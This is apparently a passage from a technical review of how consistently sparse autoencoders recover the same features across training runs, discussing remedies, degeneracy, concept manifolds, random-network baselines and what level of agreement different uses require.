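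On artificial data with 100 features of unequal frequency in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Agreement between seeds rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. In a second artificial experiment, modelled on Song and colleagues' design, the ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the others and reconstructed the data less accurately.

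On Gemma-2-2B, the early latents of ordered SAEs agreed more between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but over the whole dictionary of 4,096 latents the ordered SAEs agreed less. Late latents take part in few terms of the loss, so they get little training. Ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M trained from the same seed on different texts agreed at about 0.8, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the score is this high partly because the late latents hardly moved from their shared starting values.

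### Anchoring directions to data

Fel, Lubana and coauthors designed the archetypal SAEs described above to keep directions close to the data, and out of regions with no activations. Each direction must be a weighted average of cluster centres, with no negative weights.

Brzozowski and Chung traced the agreement between runs to the shared start. The archetypal restriction doesn't increase that agreement. Full archetypal SAEs had an average cosine similarity between runs of 0.76 on DINOv2 and 0.83 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for ordinary TopK SAEs with the same start. On Pythia-160M, the restriction reduced explained variance from 0.91 to 0.76. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

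### Training SAEs side by side

Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and coauthors proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs in parallel and adds a penalty when their features differ. They reasoned that features shared by several SAEs are more likely to reflect something in the input. Brzozowski and Chung point out that using two SAEs doubles the compute needed for training.

A high score between SAEs trained in this way is weak evidence that separate training runs find the same features, because the training objective directly rewards a high score. A fair test would be to train two such groups separately, from different seeds, and compare an SAE from one group with an SAE from the other.

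### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty acts only on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m, the fraction of live latents that were strictly shared across training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

With k = 40, the penalty reduced the number of latents that passed the study's test for live latents from all 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. The researchers suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents, which would have tested this.

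In the study of weight penalties, the match rate without a penalty is also suspiciously low. Fewer than 10% of the unpenalised latents had a match of at least 0.7 in another run. Lim and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model and found that 64% of features had such a match in both other runs. They used half as many latents, but a gap this large suggests that the unpenalised SAEs were far from converged. Longer training might have produced much of the penalty's improvement without killing 90% of the latents.

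Gerasimov and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction error to give more weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. This reduced the share of unstable features, so a weak training signal in those directions seems to cause some of the instability. However, the change also made reconstruction substantially worse by the usual measure.

### Pooling features from several runs

Another remedy leaves the individual runs unchanged and uses their most reproducible features to start a new SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues built the one described earlier by pooling features from many runs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. They initialized the new SAE with these directions and trained it on only about two million more tokens.

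The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed its input about as well. Its latents were a little easier to explain, with an average detection score of 0.85 instead of 0.82. It did slightly worse on two tests of targeted editing, which involve removing a few latents to change what a classifier can detect. It scored 0.258 instead of 0.269 on one and 0.090 instead of 0.107 on the other.

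A modest number of source runs was enough, but the method still takes several times as much compute as training a single SAE. It also doesn't explain why the runs differed, because it discards the features that differ between them.

### Can a method impose agreement?

It is easy to increase agreement between runs without finding more accurate features. Two runs with the same seed, data and code produce identical dictionaries, but their agreement is not evidence about the network. A less obvious version of this problem could affect several of these remedies. Suppose some activations fill a flat disc evenly. Any two perpendicular directions in the disc describe them equally well, so runs with different seeds learn different pairs. If we add a tiny penalty that favours directions close to the first coordinate axis, every run learns the same pair, even though it describes the activations no better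 than the others.

A training method can make SAEs agree without showing that the features they agree on are the only valid ones. This problem is clearest for archetypal SAEs, since giving SAEs a shared starting point, with no other change, produces even more agreement. It applies equally to SAEs trained side by side, as long as researchers compare them only with each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for ordered SAEs, writing that the ordered loss "effectively selects a canonical basis" and that a wrong order could suppress equally valid alternatives. Their artificial features had a true order, by frequency, but it isn't known whether the features of a real layer have one.

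The objection also applies to the penalty on total activity, and so to both ReLU SAEs and ConSDL. Among codes that reconstruct an activation equally well, the penalty favours the one with the lowest total activity. The network may or may not organise its features that way. ConSDL's success on artificial data shows that this preference leads to the right answer when activations are sparse sums of nearly unrelated directions, but it is in question whether a real network's activations have that form.

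Weight penalties may do something similar when they determine which latents survive. Allowing negative strengths is a milder case. It makes a direction and its opposite count as one feature, which by definition removes a possible source of disagreement. On real activations, it also slightly increased the reconstruction error.

Longer training and aligned training are the least likely to have raised agreement merely by favouring one of several equally good solutions. Longer training adds no new preference between solutions, and aligned training also improved reconstruction, which a choice between equally good solutions would leave unchanged. Pooling is an intermediate case. Nothing pushed the source runs towards each other, so a feature's appearance in most of them is evidence for including it in the pool. But runs of the same kind can also repeat the same mistake. If feature absorption makes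 a general latent for words that start with "s" always fail on "short", the flawed latent could reappear in every run and enter the pool.

Comparing different methods with each other would be a better test than comparing repeated runs of the same method. If an ordered SAE and a sparse coding method found the same features, neither method's built-in preference could explain the agreement. *Beyond SAEs* includes a partial comparison of this kind, on CLIP. A ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, and five ConSDL latents had cosines above 0.7 with it, but these responded to more specific things, such as the necks of bottles, bubbles, and beer in glasses. In all four models, latents from several types of SAE matched multiple ConSDL latents more often than ConSDL latents matched multiple SAE latents. So even a method that finds similar features each time it is trained can divide the same material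 differently from another reasonable method.

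## How much of it reflects the structure of the activations?

Even with better training methods, runs still disagreed a good deal on real activations. Some of this disagreement may come from degeneracy, where a region of activation space has no preferred set of directions, so different runs learn different latents for it.

As with the flat disc described earlier, no pair of directions is special on a circle. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one, and let u′ and v′ be the same pair rotated by an angle φ. We can write the point at angle θ on the circle with either pair:

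cos θ · u + sin θ · v = cos(θ − φ) · u′ + sin(θ − φ) · v′

Both descriptions are exact and use two directions. Latents normally can't have negative strengths, so an SAE needs four directions here (u, v and their opposites). It still uses at most two at a time, and any rotation of the four works equally well. If the points clustered at a few angles, directions pointing at the clusters would give sparser codes, so optimizing for sparsity would select those directions.

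### The subspace of the unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features in their GPT-2 SAEs have something in common as a group, even though they don't match one by one. They first measured how many dimensions the group occupies. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes for a group of directions and gives each axis a size σ, which is large if the group extends far along that axis. The effective rank converts these sizes into a number of dimensions:

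pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Two axes of equal size give an effective rank of 2, and two axes with sizes in the ratio 4 to 1 give 1.65. Larger groups tend to fill more dimensions, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared samples with the same number of features:

| Share of other runs in which the features reappear | Effective rank | As a share of 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
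| At most 1% | 451 | 0.59 |
| At most 5% | 498 | 0.65 |
| At least 95% | 621 | 0.81 |
| At least 99% | 617 | 0.80 |

Even 768 random directions would have an effective rank of only about 620, so the full 768 is not a realistic comparison. The unstable features occupy 20% to 27% fewer dimensions than the stable ones, so they are somewhat confined, but 450 dimensions is still a large space.

The next test was whether the group occupies the same dimensions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues took the r largest axes of the unstable features in run A and measured how much of the unstable features in run B lies along them:

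share captured = ‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖²

Here X_B contains run B's unstable directions, and P_A removes everything outside run A's r axes. On average across pairs of the 96 runs, run A's axes captured nearly as much of X_B as run B's own best axes did.

This result is hard to judge without a baseline. On average, any r of the 768 dimensions capture r/768 of a random direction's squared length, so a few hundred axes capture a large share of it whatever the features are. Stable features also pass the same test. Two runs could also share their main axes because the activations vary more in some directions than in others.

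A classifier gives better evidence that unstable features have a region of their own. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to other runs, where it did almost as well. For features with no match in any other run, its F1 score was about 0.73, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. F1 combines the share of unstable features the classifier finds with how often it is right when it calls a feature unstable. The result shows that the directions of unstable features are not random. They lean towards one side of activation space, though they may not lie in a common subspace.

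However, features can share a region without their directions being ambiguous. Only about three unstable features are active on a typical token, and by the spark condition, sparse codes with three active features can be unique in as few as six dimensions. Sparsity would fail to determine the directions only if many features shared a much smaller space. The unstable features could consist of many such groups, since 225 separate planes would together fill 450 dimensions, but measurements on all the unstable features together can't show whether they do.

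### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data to show that crowding features into a small subspace can cause instability. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had random directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and the researchers trained TopK SAEs on these activations with different seeds.

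The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, and these features reappeared in nearly every run. The planar features reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and their latents matched the true directions poorly. But the subspaces these latents spanned were more alike across runs than chance would predict. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same contrast with other values of k and other sizes of shared subspace.

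Differences between runs in the directions learned within the plane can't fully explain why so few latents reappeared. A cutoff of 0.7 accepts any direction within about 46 degrees on either side of a latent, which covers a quarter of a circle. If another run had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, the chance that none fell within 46 degrees of a given latent would be about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so nearly every planar latent would have reappeared. The probability of reappearing was only 0.25, so many of the latents must point well out of the plane, perhaps because they mix planar features with others.

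A further test suggests that the data did contain information about the true directions, so ambiguous data doesn't fully explain the SAE's failure to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which only one unstable latent was active and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's direction. They then clustered the resulting vectors, and the cluster centres were considerably closer to the true planar features than the original latents were. However, the method required knowing the number of planar features, and using the corrected directions didn't improve reconstruction.

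### Concepts on a curve

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that activations for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order. In the language model Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Monday" lies slightly from Monday towards Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

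Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what SAEs do with such shapes, which they call manifolds. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they found curved arrangements for days, colours, temperatures and years, among others. They distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent a curve:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve, as u and v span the circle.
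- In tiling, different latents cover different parts of the curve.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents share the work, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, and all of them mostly diluted the curves, needing far more latents to reconstruct a curve well than the number of dimensions it occupied. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others indicated the decade. In artificial data with four curves present at a time, the SAEs captured the curves best at around k = 4 and less well at lower or higher k.

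Bhalla and colleagues argue that runs disagree because many bases or tilings can represent one curve equally well. Their main experiments compare types of SAE rather than seeds, so this explanation is an inference. It also works less well for a circle. Suppose one run covers the circle with seven evenly spaced latents, and another uses seven rotated as far from these as possible. The nearest latents are then about 26 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.90, so they would all count as shared under the usual cutoff. Even with only four latents per run, the worst case is a cosine of 0.71. Curved surfaces that fill more dimensions leave more room for real mismatches.

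Curvature alone doesn't rule out a unique answer. Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and they prove that the patches are unique under certain conditions, which current SAEs don't meet.

The days of the week may not even be a real example of a continuous curve. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for inputs whose activations fall between two neighbouring days. They tried the following in Llama 3.1 8B:

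- Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.
- Expressing uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction, instead of around the circle towards the other day.
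- In ordinary web text, activations for each day were widely scattered. But most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together, and after Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

This is almost the ideal case for an SAE. With one latent per day, whose strength depends on how certain the day is, an SAE could describe each of these activations using a single active latent, and no rotated set of latents would do as well. So sparsity probably does single out one set of latents for days of the week, the usual example of a multidimensional concept. Colours and temperatures vary continuously and are better candidates for degeneracy, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test them.

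### Parents and children

Degeneracy can also arise without a curve, when one feature is active only if another is. The identity from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* lets us add or subtract part of the parent's direction in the child's and adjust the parent's strength to compensate. For example, suppose an activation contains "pet" with strength 3 and direction a, and "dog" with strength 2 and a perpendicular direction b. All of these describe it exactly:

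| "Pet" strength | "Dog" direction | Sum | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | b − a | 5a + 2(b − a) | 7.8 |
| 3 | b | 3a + 2b | 5.0 |
| 1 | b + a | 1a + 2(b + a) | 3.8 |
| 0 | b + 1.5a | 2(b + 1.5a) | 3.6 |

(The last column uses directions rescaled to length one, as in a real SAE.)

In the first three rows, both latents are active on the same inputs as before, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity distinguishes these rows. Because b − a and b + a are perpendicular, two SAEs could have "dog" latents that are active on exactly the same inputs but whose directions have a cosine of 0. We can subtract any amount of the parent's direction from the "dog" direction, but we can add it only while the parent's strength stays above zero on every input with a dog. In the last row, that strength reaches zero and the "pet" latent is inactive, which is absorption.

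The table suggests one reason why ReLU SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The ReLU penalty favours the lower rows, so it pushes every run towards absorption rather than towards the true directions. TopK does not favour any of the first three rows over the other two. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

This ambiguity could arise in many places. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest Gemini SAE, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. But if it were a major source of disagreement, matching latents by activity should find many matches that matching by direction misses. When Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, activity gave slightly fewer matches than direction. Making the same comparison between SAEs trained from different seeds on a language model's internal activations would be a better test.

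### Does degeneracy explain the unstable features?

Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one way instability can arise, and don't claim it explains every unstable feature. The crowding result seems to count against this explanation, because features packed into small subspaces would be crowded, yet crowded features are more likely to reappear.

Lim and colleagues also argue against the idea that crowded features appear stable only because each run has some direction nearby in a shared subspace. They show that matched latents are active on the same tokens, which supports the matches they found but doesn't explain the features that had no match. Unmatched features could still lie in a broad shared region without being crowded. Among 1,600 random directions in 500 dimensions, the one nearest a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.17 with it, so runs could fill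 the same region with completely different latents.

These results make exact degeneracy in small subspaces an unlikely explanation for most unstable features. It seems more plausible that the signals are weak and different sets of directions reconstruct them almost equally well. The unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so two sets of directions could differ in quality by less than the SAE's remaining error, and training would only weakly favor the better one. This would also fit the finding that giving more weight to directions with little variation reduced the unstable share.

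Li's experiments on vision models seem at first to provide more evidence against degeneracy. If two runs describe the same region differently, some combination of latents from one should replace a latent from the other. Li fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the second SAE, but in each setting at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs with weak matches passed the ablation test this way.

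However, this method would also fail on the circle, where the degeneracy is exact. Each weight can change the size of a latent's contribution but not its direction. If one run uses u and v, and another uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, u′ and v′, the best weights still leave an error of 0.5 when replacing u alone, twice the limit in Li's test. But removing both u and v has exactly the same effect as removing both u′ and v′. A fair test of degeneracy would therefore remove whole groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues find such groups by looking at which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They found that this worked much better than grouping latents by cosine similarity, but they haven't used it to compare seeds.

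### Does the network prefer particular directions?

Even if no set of directions stands out in the activations, the network might use one set in particular. Later layers could depend on u but not on v, in which case u would be a better feature than any rotated alternative. The activations can also have a clear structure that the network doesn't use. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its training can't detect either case.

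*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle, but it works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the addition.

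The addition itself does seem to use planes as units. Feucht and colleagues traced much of it to 28 neurons in one layer, in groups that each work in a separate plane. For example, one plane represents the last digit of the sum as an angle on a circle with ten positions. Several neurons push in different directions within the plane, which combine to point to the answer. No single neuron's direction is the feature, and any pair of axes in the plane could describe the angle. This is a reasonable candidate for degeneracy in the computation, although sparsity might still favour one direction per digit. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals in these planes ten times as strong as normal to change the model's answers, so later layers may also use something else.

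Steering experiments also suggest that the shape of a curve affects the network's output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along a curve of activations match distances between the outputs they produce. Gupta and colleagues found that this depends on the layer they steer. When they moved activations around the circle of weekdays close to the output, Llama's predictions changed smoothly. At layer 2, the predictions hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days.

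Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a late layer responds to small changes at layer 2. The response was weakest along seven lines running outwards through the days. Part of this effect comes from the tokens for the days themselves, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those tokens. So for weekdays, the same seven directions seem to stand out both in the activations and in how later layers respond to them.

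Li's results show that differences between runs usually reach the output. If later layers ignored how an SAE divided up a region, removing either a latent or its partner could change the output in the same way even when the two contributed differently at the layer. This was rare, since the mismatch at the layer almost always predicted the result at the output. In one of the few exceptions, the later layers increased the error from 0.18 at the layer to 0.45 at the output, and this persisted on new images. These tests show that removing different latents has different effects, but not which set of directions the network uses.

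Gupta and colleagues' method could help settle this for unstable features. Researchers would take a small group of latents that span the same subspace in several runs, change the activation in many directions within that subspace, and measure the network's response. If the response were the same in every direction, the choice between the runs' latents would be arbitrary for the network as well as for the SAE. If the response were much stronger or weaker in a few directions, those would be the directions to look for, and runs whose latents pointed in other directions would have missed them.

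## What shared fraction would be reassuring?

If two runs share 75% of their features, whether that is reassuring depends partly on how someone plans to use the features. Agreement shows that a feature doesn't depend on the seed, but not that it reflects anything the network has learned or is a meaningful unit.

### A network that has learned nothing

One way to test the first of these is to train SAEs on a network with random weights. It has the same architecture as a trained network and processes the same text, but has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly, however, so someone who checked only the explanations might not have noticed that the network was untrained.

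*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports the same problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. They also tested a trained model on pure noise, giving it a new random vector each time a token appeared. The explanations scored close to chance when the input was noise, but those for models with random weights scored much more like those for trained models. The gap between trained and random models was narrower in the larger models than in the smallest one.

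A network with random weights still produces similar activations when a token is repeated, and common words are still common. The researchers suggest that random networks may largely preserve the structure of the text, which gives an SAE simple patterns to find. In the trained models, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if the network built up more abstract features.

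This may also explain why features in the random GPT-2 rarely reappeared. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, roughly three times the number of latents in the SAEs. If the activations mostly reflect individual tokens, each run has to omit or combine many of them, as may happen with word fragments in the trained GPT-2. The runs would then disagree because there are too many simple features to fit, not because there are no features to find. Nobody has tested this explanation.

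Agreement between runs distinguished the trained GPT-2 from the random one more clearly than explanation scores did. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer's SAE. This could be because GPT-2 carries these features forward, or because SAEs favour the same strong directions in both layers.

### Agreement without truth, and truth without agreement

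Principal components show that a method can be perfectly repeatable without finding meaningful units. They come from a fixed calculation with no random start, so two people who use the same activations get the same components, apart from their signs and any ties. But a layer with 768 dimensions has at most 768 components. If the layer stores thousands of features, most of them can't have a component of their own, and repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal this.

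Changing the data is a harder test. As described earlier, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that far more SAE directions than principal components matched between text collections. So SAE features are more than a repeatable summary of one dataset, though SAEs trained on different data could still share the same bias.

Favouring common features is one such bias. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct average number active. They explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered only 43% of the features, and three other types recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features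 were among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't compare seeds in this experiment. But if each run mainly recovers the most common features, different runs will tend to find the same common features and miss the same rare ones. Agreement between runs would then not be evidence that the rare features don't exist.

Two runs can also share few features even when every feature they learn is real. Suppose a layer has 163,840 equally common features, and each run perfectly recovers a random 16,384 of them. The two runs would share only about 10% of their features. Song and colleagues saw something similar in artificial data when the dictionary was the wrong size.

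We can still draw a firm conclusion from a missing match. If two latents each have a cosine of at least c with the same true direction, and c is at least 0.71, the cosine between them is at least

2c² − 1

If two latents each have a cosine similarity of c with the same true feature, their cosine similarity with each other is at least 2c² − 1, which reaches 0.7 when c is about 0.92. So if a latent in one run has no match at 0.7 in the other, the two runs can't both have recovered its feature with a cosine of 0.92 or more. Either the first latent is inaccurate or the second run missed the feature. A good match doesn't show that both runs recovered the feature, because two latents can be identical and both wrong.

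### How much agreement do researchers ask for?

Researchers draw quite different conclusions from these results, and none of the main positions comes with a pass mark.

Paulo and Belrose require the least agreement between SAEs. They regard the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete and universal list. In their view, finding features means dividing that space into useful categories, which researchers can then divide further. Two SAEs could therefore divide it differently and both be useful, without either having to be the correct one.

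This makes usefulness the main standard, but usefulness is hard to measure. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with SAEs that could learn only in part. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could turn by no more than about 37 degrees, and in a third the encoder rows stayed random. These restricted SAEs did almost as well on standard tests:

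| Test | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Two SAEs with fixed decoder directions and different seeds would agree only as much as chance predicts. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a failure to learn that the usual tests would barely detect.

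That supports Song and colleagues' view that high consistency is an "achievable and necessary standard". They argue that it is achievable because their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of about 0.8, and necessary because researchers can't build on each other's results if the features change with every run. They want anyone who designs, compares or publishes SAEs to report consistency. For a single applied project, they accept that longer training or a wider search of settings may be a better use of compute, as long as the researchers mention the missing consistency test as a limitation.

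Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for certain uses, including overseeing and steering models. They argue that if a network has one true mechanism and two SAEs suggest different ones, the SAEs can't both be right. This holds only if the SAEs give competing descriptions. Two incomplete lists of features can both be correct, and so can two sets of axes for the same plane. But their argument is hard to avoid for anyone who claims that SAEs reliably recover a single true set of features, because a reliable method would recover the same set twice.

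More agreement doesn't necessarily make an SAE more useful. When Nelson and colleagues let features have negative strengths in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, runs agreed more, but accuracy at detecting known concepts barely changed, from 0.909 to 0.906. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly more than before.

Peng and colleagues are the most optimistic, since they expect larger SAEs to recover more of a fixed set of basic features. They compare these features to concepts like knees and rivers, which nearly all human languages have words for even though their vocabularies differ. In their embedding models, more common features were more likely to persist in larger SAEs. Larger SAEs had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones.

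This view seems to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs diverge as they grow. But the number of shared features can rise while the percentage falls, as it did for the Gemini embedding model when only the seed changed:

| Latents | Share matched in another run | Number matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | about 470 |
| 4,096 | 87% | about 3,600 |
| 32,768 | 55% | about 18,000 |

The largest of the three dictionaries here has the lowest agreement but by far the most repeatable features, so it is the best for someone who wants a collection of reliable features and the worst for someone who wants every latent to be reliable. We would need to see the same pattern in more language models' internal activations before treating it as general. Even a growing core of repeatable features could partly reflect a bias that all the SAEs share.

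### Why one percentage is not enough

A single percentage, such as Paulo and Belrose's 42%, leaves out a lot of information. The calculations below rely on simplified assumptions, so they are only illustrations.

As described earlier, equal chances of reappearing would leave only 1.3% of features missing from all eight other runs in the nine-run experiment, instead of about 35%. We can reproduce both the 42% and the 35% by assuming two groups. If 35% of features never reappear and the other 65% each have a 65% chance of reappearing, the average is

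0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42

Real features probably vary more gradually than this, but the average of 42% describes neither the recurring core nor the long tail.

The difference also matters for estimating how many features there are in total. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. If each run drew 32,768 features at random from a fixed pool, and two runs shared 42%, the pool would contain

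32,768 / 0.42 ≈ 78,000

This method assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. Features that nearly every run finds increase the overlap, so the method underestimates the total. The nine runs alone contain about 103,000 latents with no counterpart in any other run, so the estimate of 78,000 is too low.

We can roughly count the features represented by the other 192,000 or so latents in the nine dictionaries. If we group matching latents together, each group contains between two and nine of them, so they represent between 21,000 and 96,000 distinct features. That brings the total across the nine runs to about 124,000 to 199,000, and a tenth run would probably add thousands more. But this is a count of directions that are distinct under a particular matching rule. Some may be badly learned, and others may be different descriptions of the same thing, so the total isn't an estimate of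 how many features the network uses.

### A complete list

The most demanding use is to list every feature in a network and check that none of them is dangerous. This would only work if new runs stopped finding new features, and the nine-run experiment was far from that point.

If a feature has probability p of appearing in any one run, the chance that it is missing from all of n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

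We would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding a feature that appears in 10% of runs, and 299 runs for one that appears in 1%. Training more SAEs of the same kind will never reveal a feature that they always miss. A convincing list of features would therefore need almost complete agreement, including between different methods, and separate evidence that those methods can find rare features.

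### One named feature

The shared fraction for the whole dictionary is of little use to a researcher who wants to rely on one latent, such as one that seems to respond to false statements. The researcher needs to know whether that particular feature reappears in other training runs, and a few runs provide only weak evidence about that.

If the feature has a match in all of n other runs, we can be 95% confident that its reappearance probability is at least 0.05^(1/n):

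| Other runs, all with a match | Lower limit on reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A feature that appears in all three runs could still be missing from most future runs. The limits apply only to a feature chosen before the comparison. If someone searches thousands of latents for those that match in every run, some will match by luck.

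Some claims about a latent don't require it to reappear in other SAEs. If adding its direction to the activations makes a model refuse requests, and this works on new prompts, the direction has that effect even if no other SAE finds it. A researcher would need more evidence to claim that it is the network's own feature for refusal. Reappearance would help, as would evidence that its counterparts are active on the same inputs and have similar effects when removed.

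### An explanation that uses several features

Researchers often explain an output with several features that act together. The explanation reappears whole only if all of them do. If ten features each have a 75% chance of reappearing, independently of each other, the chance that all ten do is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

If each feature has a 95% chance of reappearing, the chance of recovering the whole explanation rises to 60%. For that to reach 90%, each feature would need about a 99% chance of reappearing.

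These figures depend on the features involved. Ten features from the stable core could all reappear in more than 60% of runs, but an explanation that includes one feature found in at most 5% of runs can reappear in full in at most 5% of them. The features also may not be independent. If some runs are generally better trained than others, each run will tend to find all ten features or miss several.

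The same latents also have to be active on the input. In Nelson and colleagues' ordinary TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, only about 23 of the 40 active latents were shared between runs. If an explanation used ten of the 40 chosen at random, all ten would be shared only about 0.1% of the time. The chance should be higher for real explanations because they usually rely on the strongest latents, which are probably more consistent between runs.

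Requiring the same ten latents may be too strict. A second SAE could split one feature into two and still lead to the same account of what the network does. Researchers could repeat the whole analysis with another SAE and check whether they reach the same conclusion. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as the same conclusion, because almost any two explanations can seem to agree if researchers interpret them loosely enough.

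### Exploration

Exploration doesn't require a minimum level of agreement between SAEs. A latent might lead a researcher to suspect that a model treats legal citations differently from other text, and the researcher could test this directly by changing the citations in the input. If the test supports the idea, it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have suggested it. Song and colleagues also accept that inconsistent features can be useful for exploratory work.

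Disagreement between runs can even help at this stage. Paulo and Belrose found clear features in some runs that were missing from others, so training a second SAE may give a researcher new ideas to test.

### Rare features and safety

Rare features are the hardest case for safety work. If two SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 99% of their features, 164 latents in each would still lack a match, and one of them could be the feature a safety check was meant to find.

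Keeping only stable features could make this worse by discarding rare ones. In a billion tokens, a feature active on one token in a million appears 1,000 times, while the average stable feature in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs appears about 4.4 million times. Song and colleagues warn that the rare features at risk include ones for unusual behaviours and minority groups.

The opposite mistake is to trust a stable feature too much. A latent labeled "deception" may appear in every run and still respond to only some kinds of deception, or to words that often occur alongside deception. Song and colleagues point out that consistency could give a wrong explanation more authority than it deserves.

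Researchers who know what behaviour they are worried about can collect examples of it, along with similar examples that lack it, and check whether each SAE has a latent that distinguishes the two. Peng and colleagues did this for the first letters of words. This test can reveal a feature that all the runs have missed, which comparing the runs with each other cannot do. But researchers can't collect examples of a dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of. A complete list of features would be most valuable for detecting such behaviours, but the evidence that the list is complete is also weakest for them.

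### What to report besides the percentage

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting four results together: reconstruction, agreement of directions compared with chance, agreement of activity on new data, and tests against known features or practical tasks. In its experiments, longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement of activity and function lagged behind. A researcher who measured only directions could therefore overestimate how similar the SAEs were.

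The spread of agreement matters as much as the average. A useful report would show the distribution of how often features reappear across runs, separately for common and rare features, and count dead latents on their own. It would also state the rule and cutoff used to match features, and whether the runs used the same data in the same order. A comparison with a randomly initialised network would help show how much of the agreement depends on learning.

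Song and colleagues found that two or three training runs were enough for a stable estimate of the average agreement. As the limits above show, that is far too few to establish that a particular feature reappears reliably.

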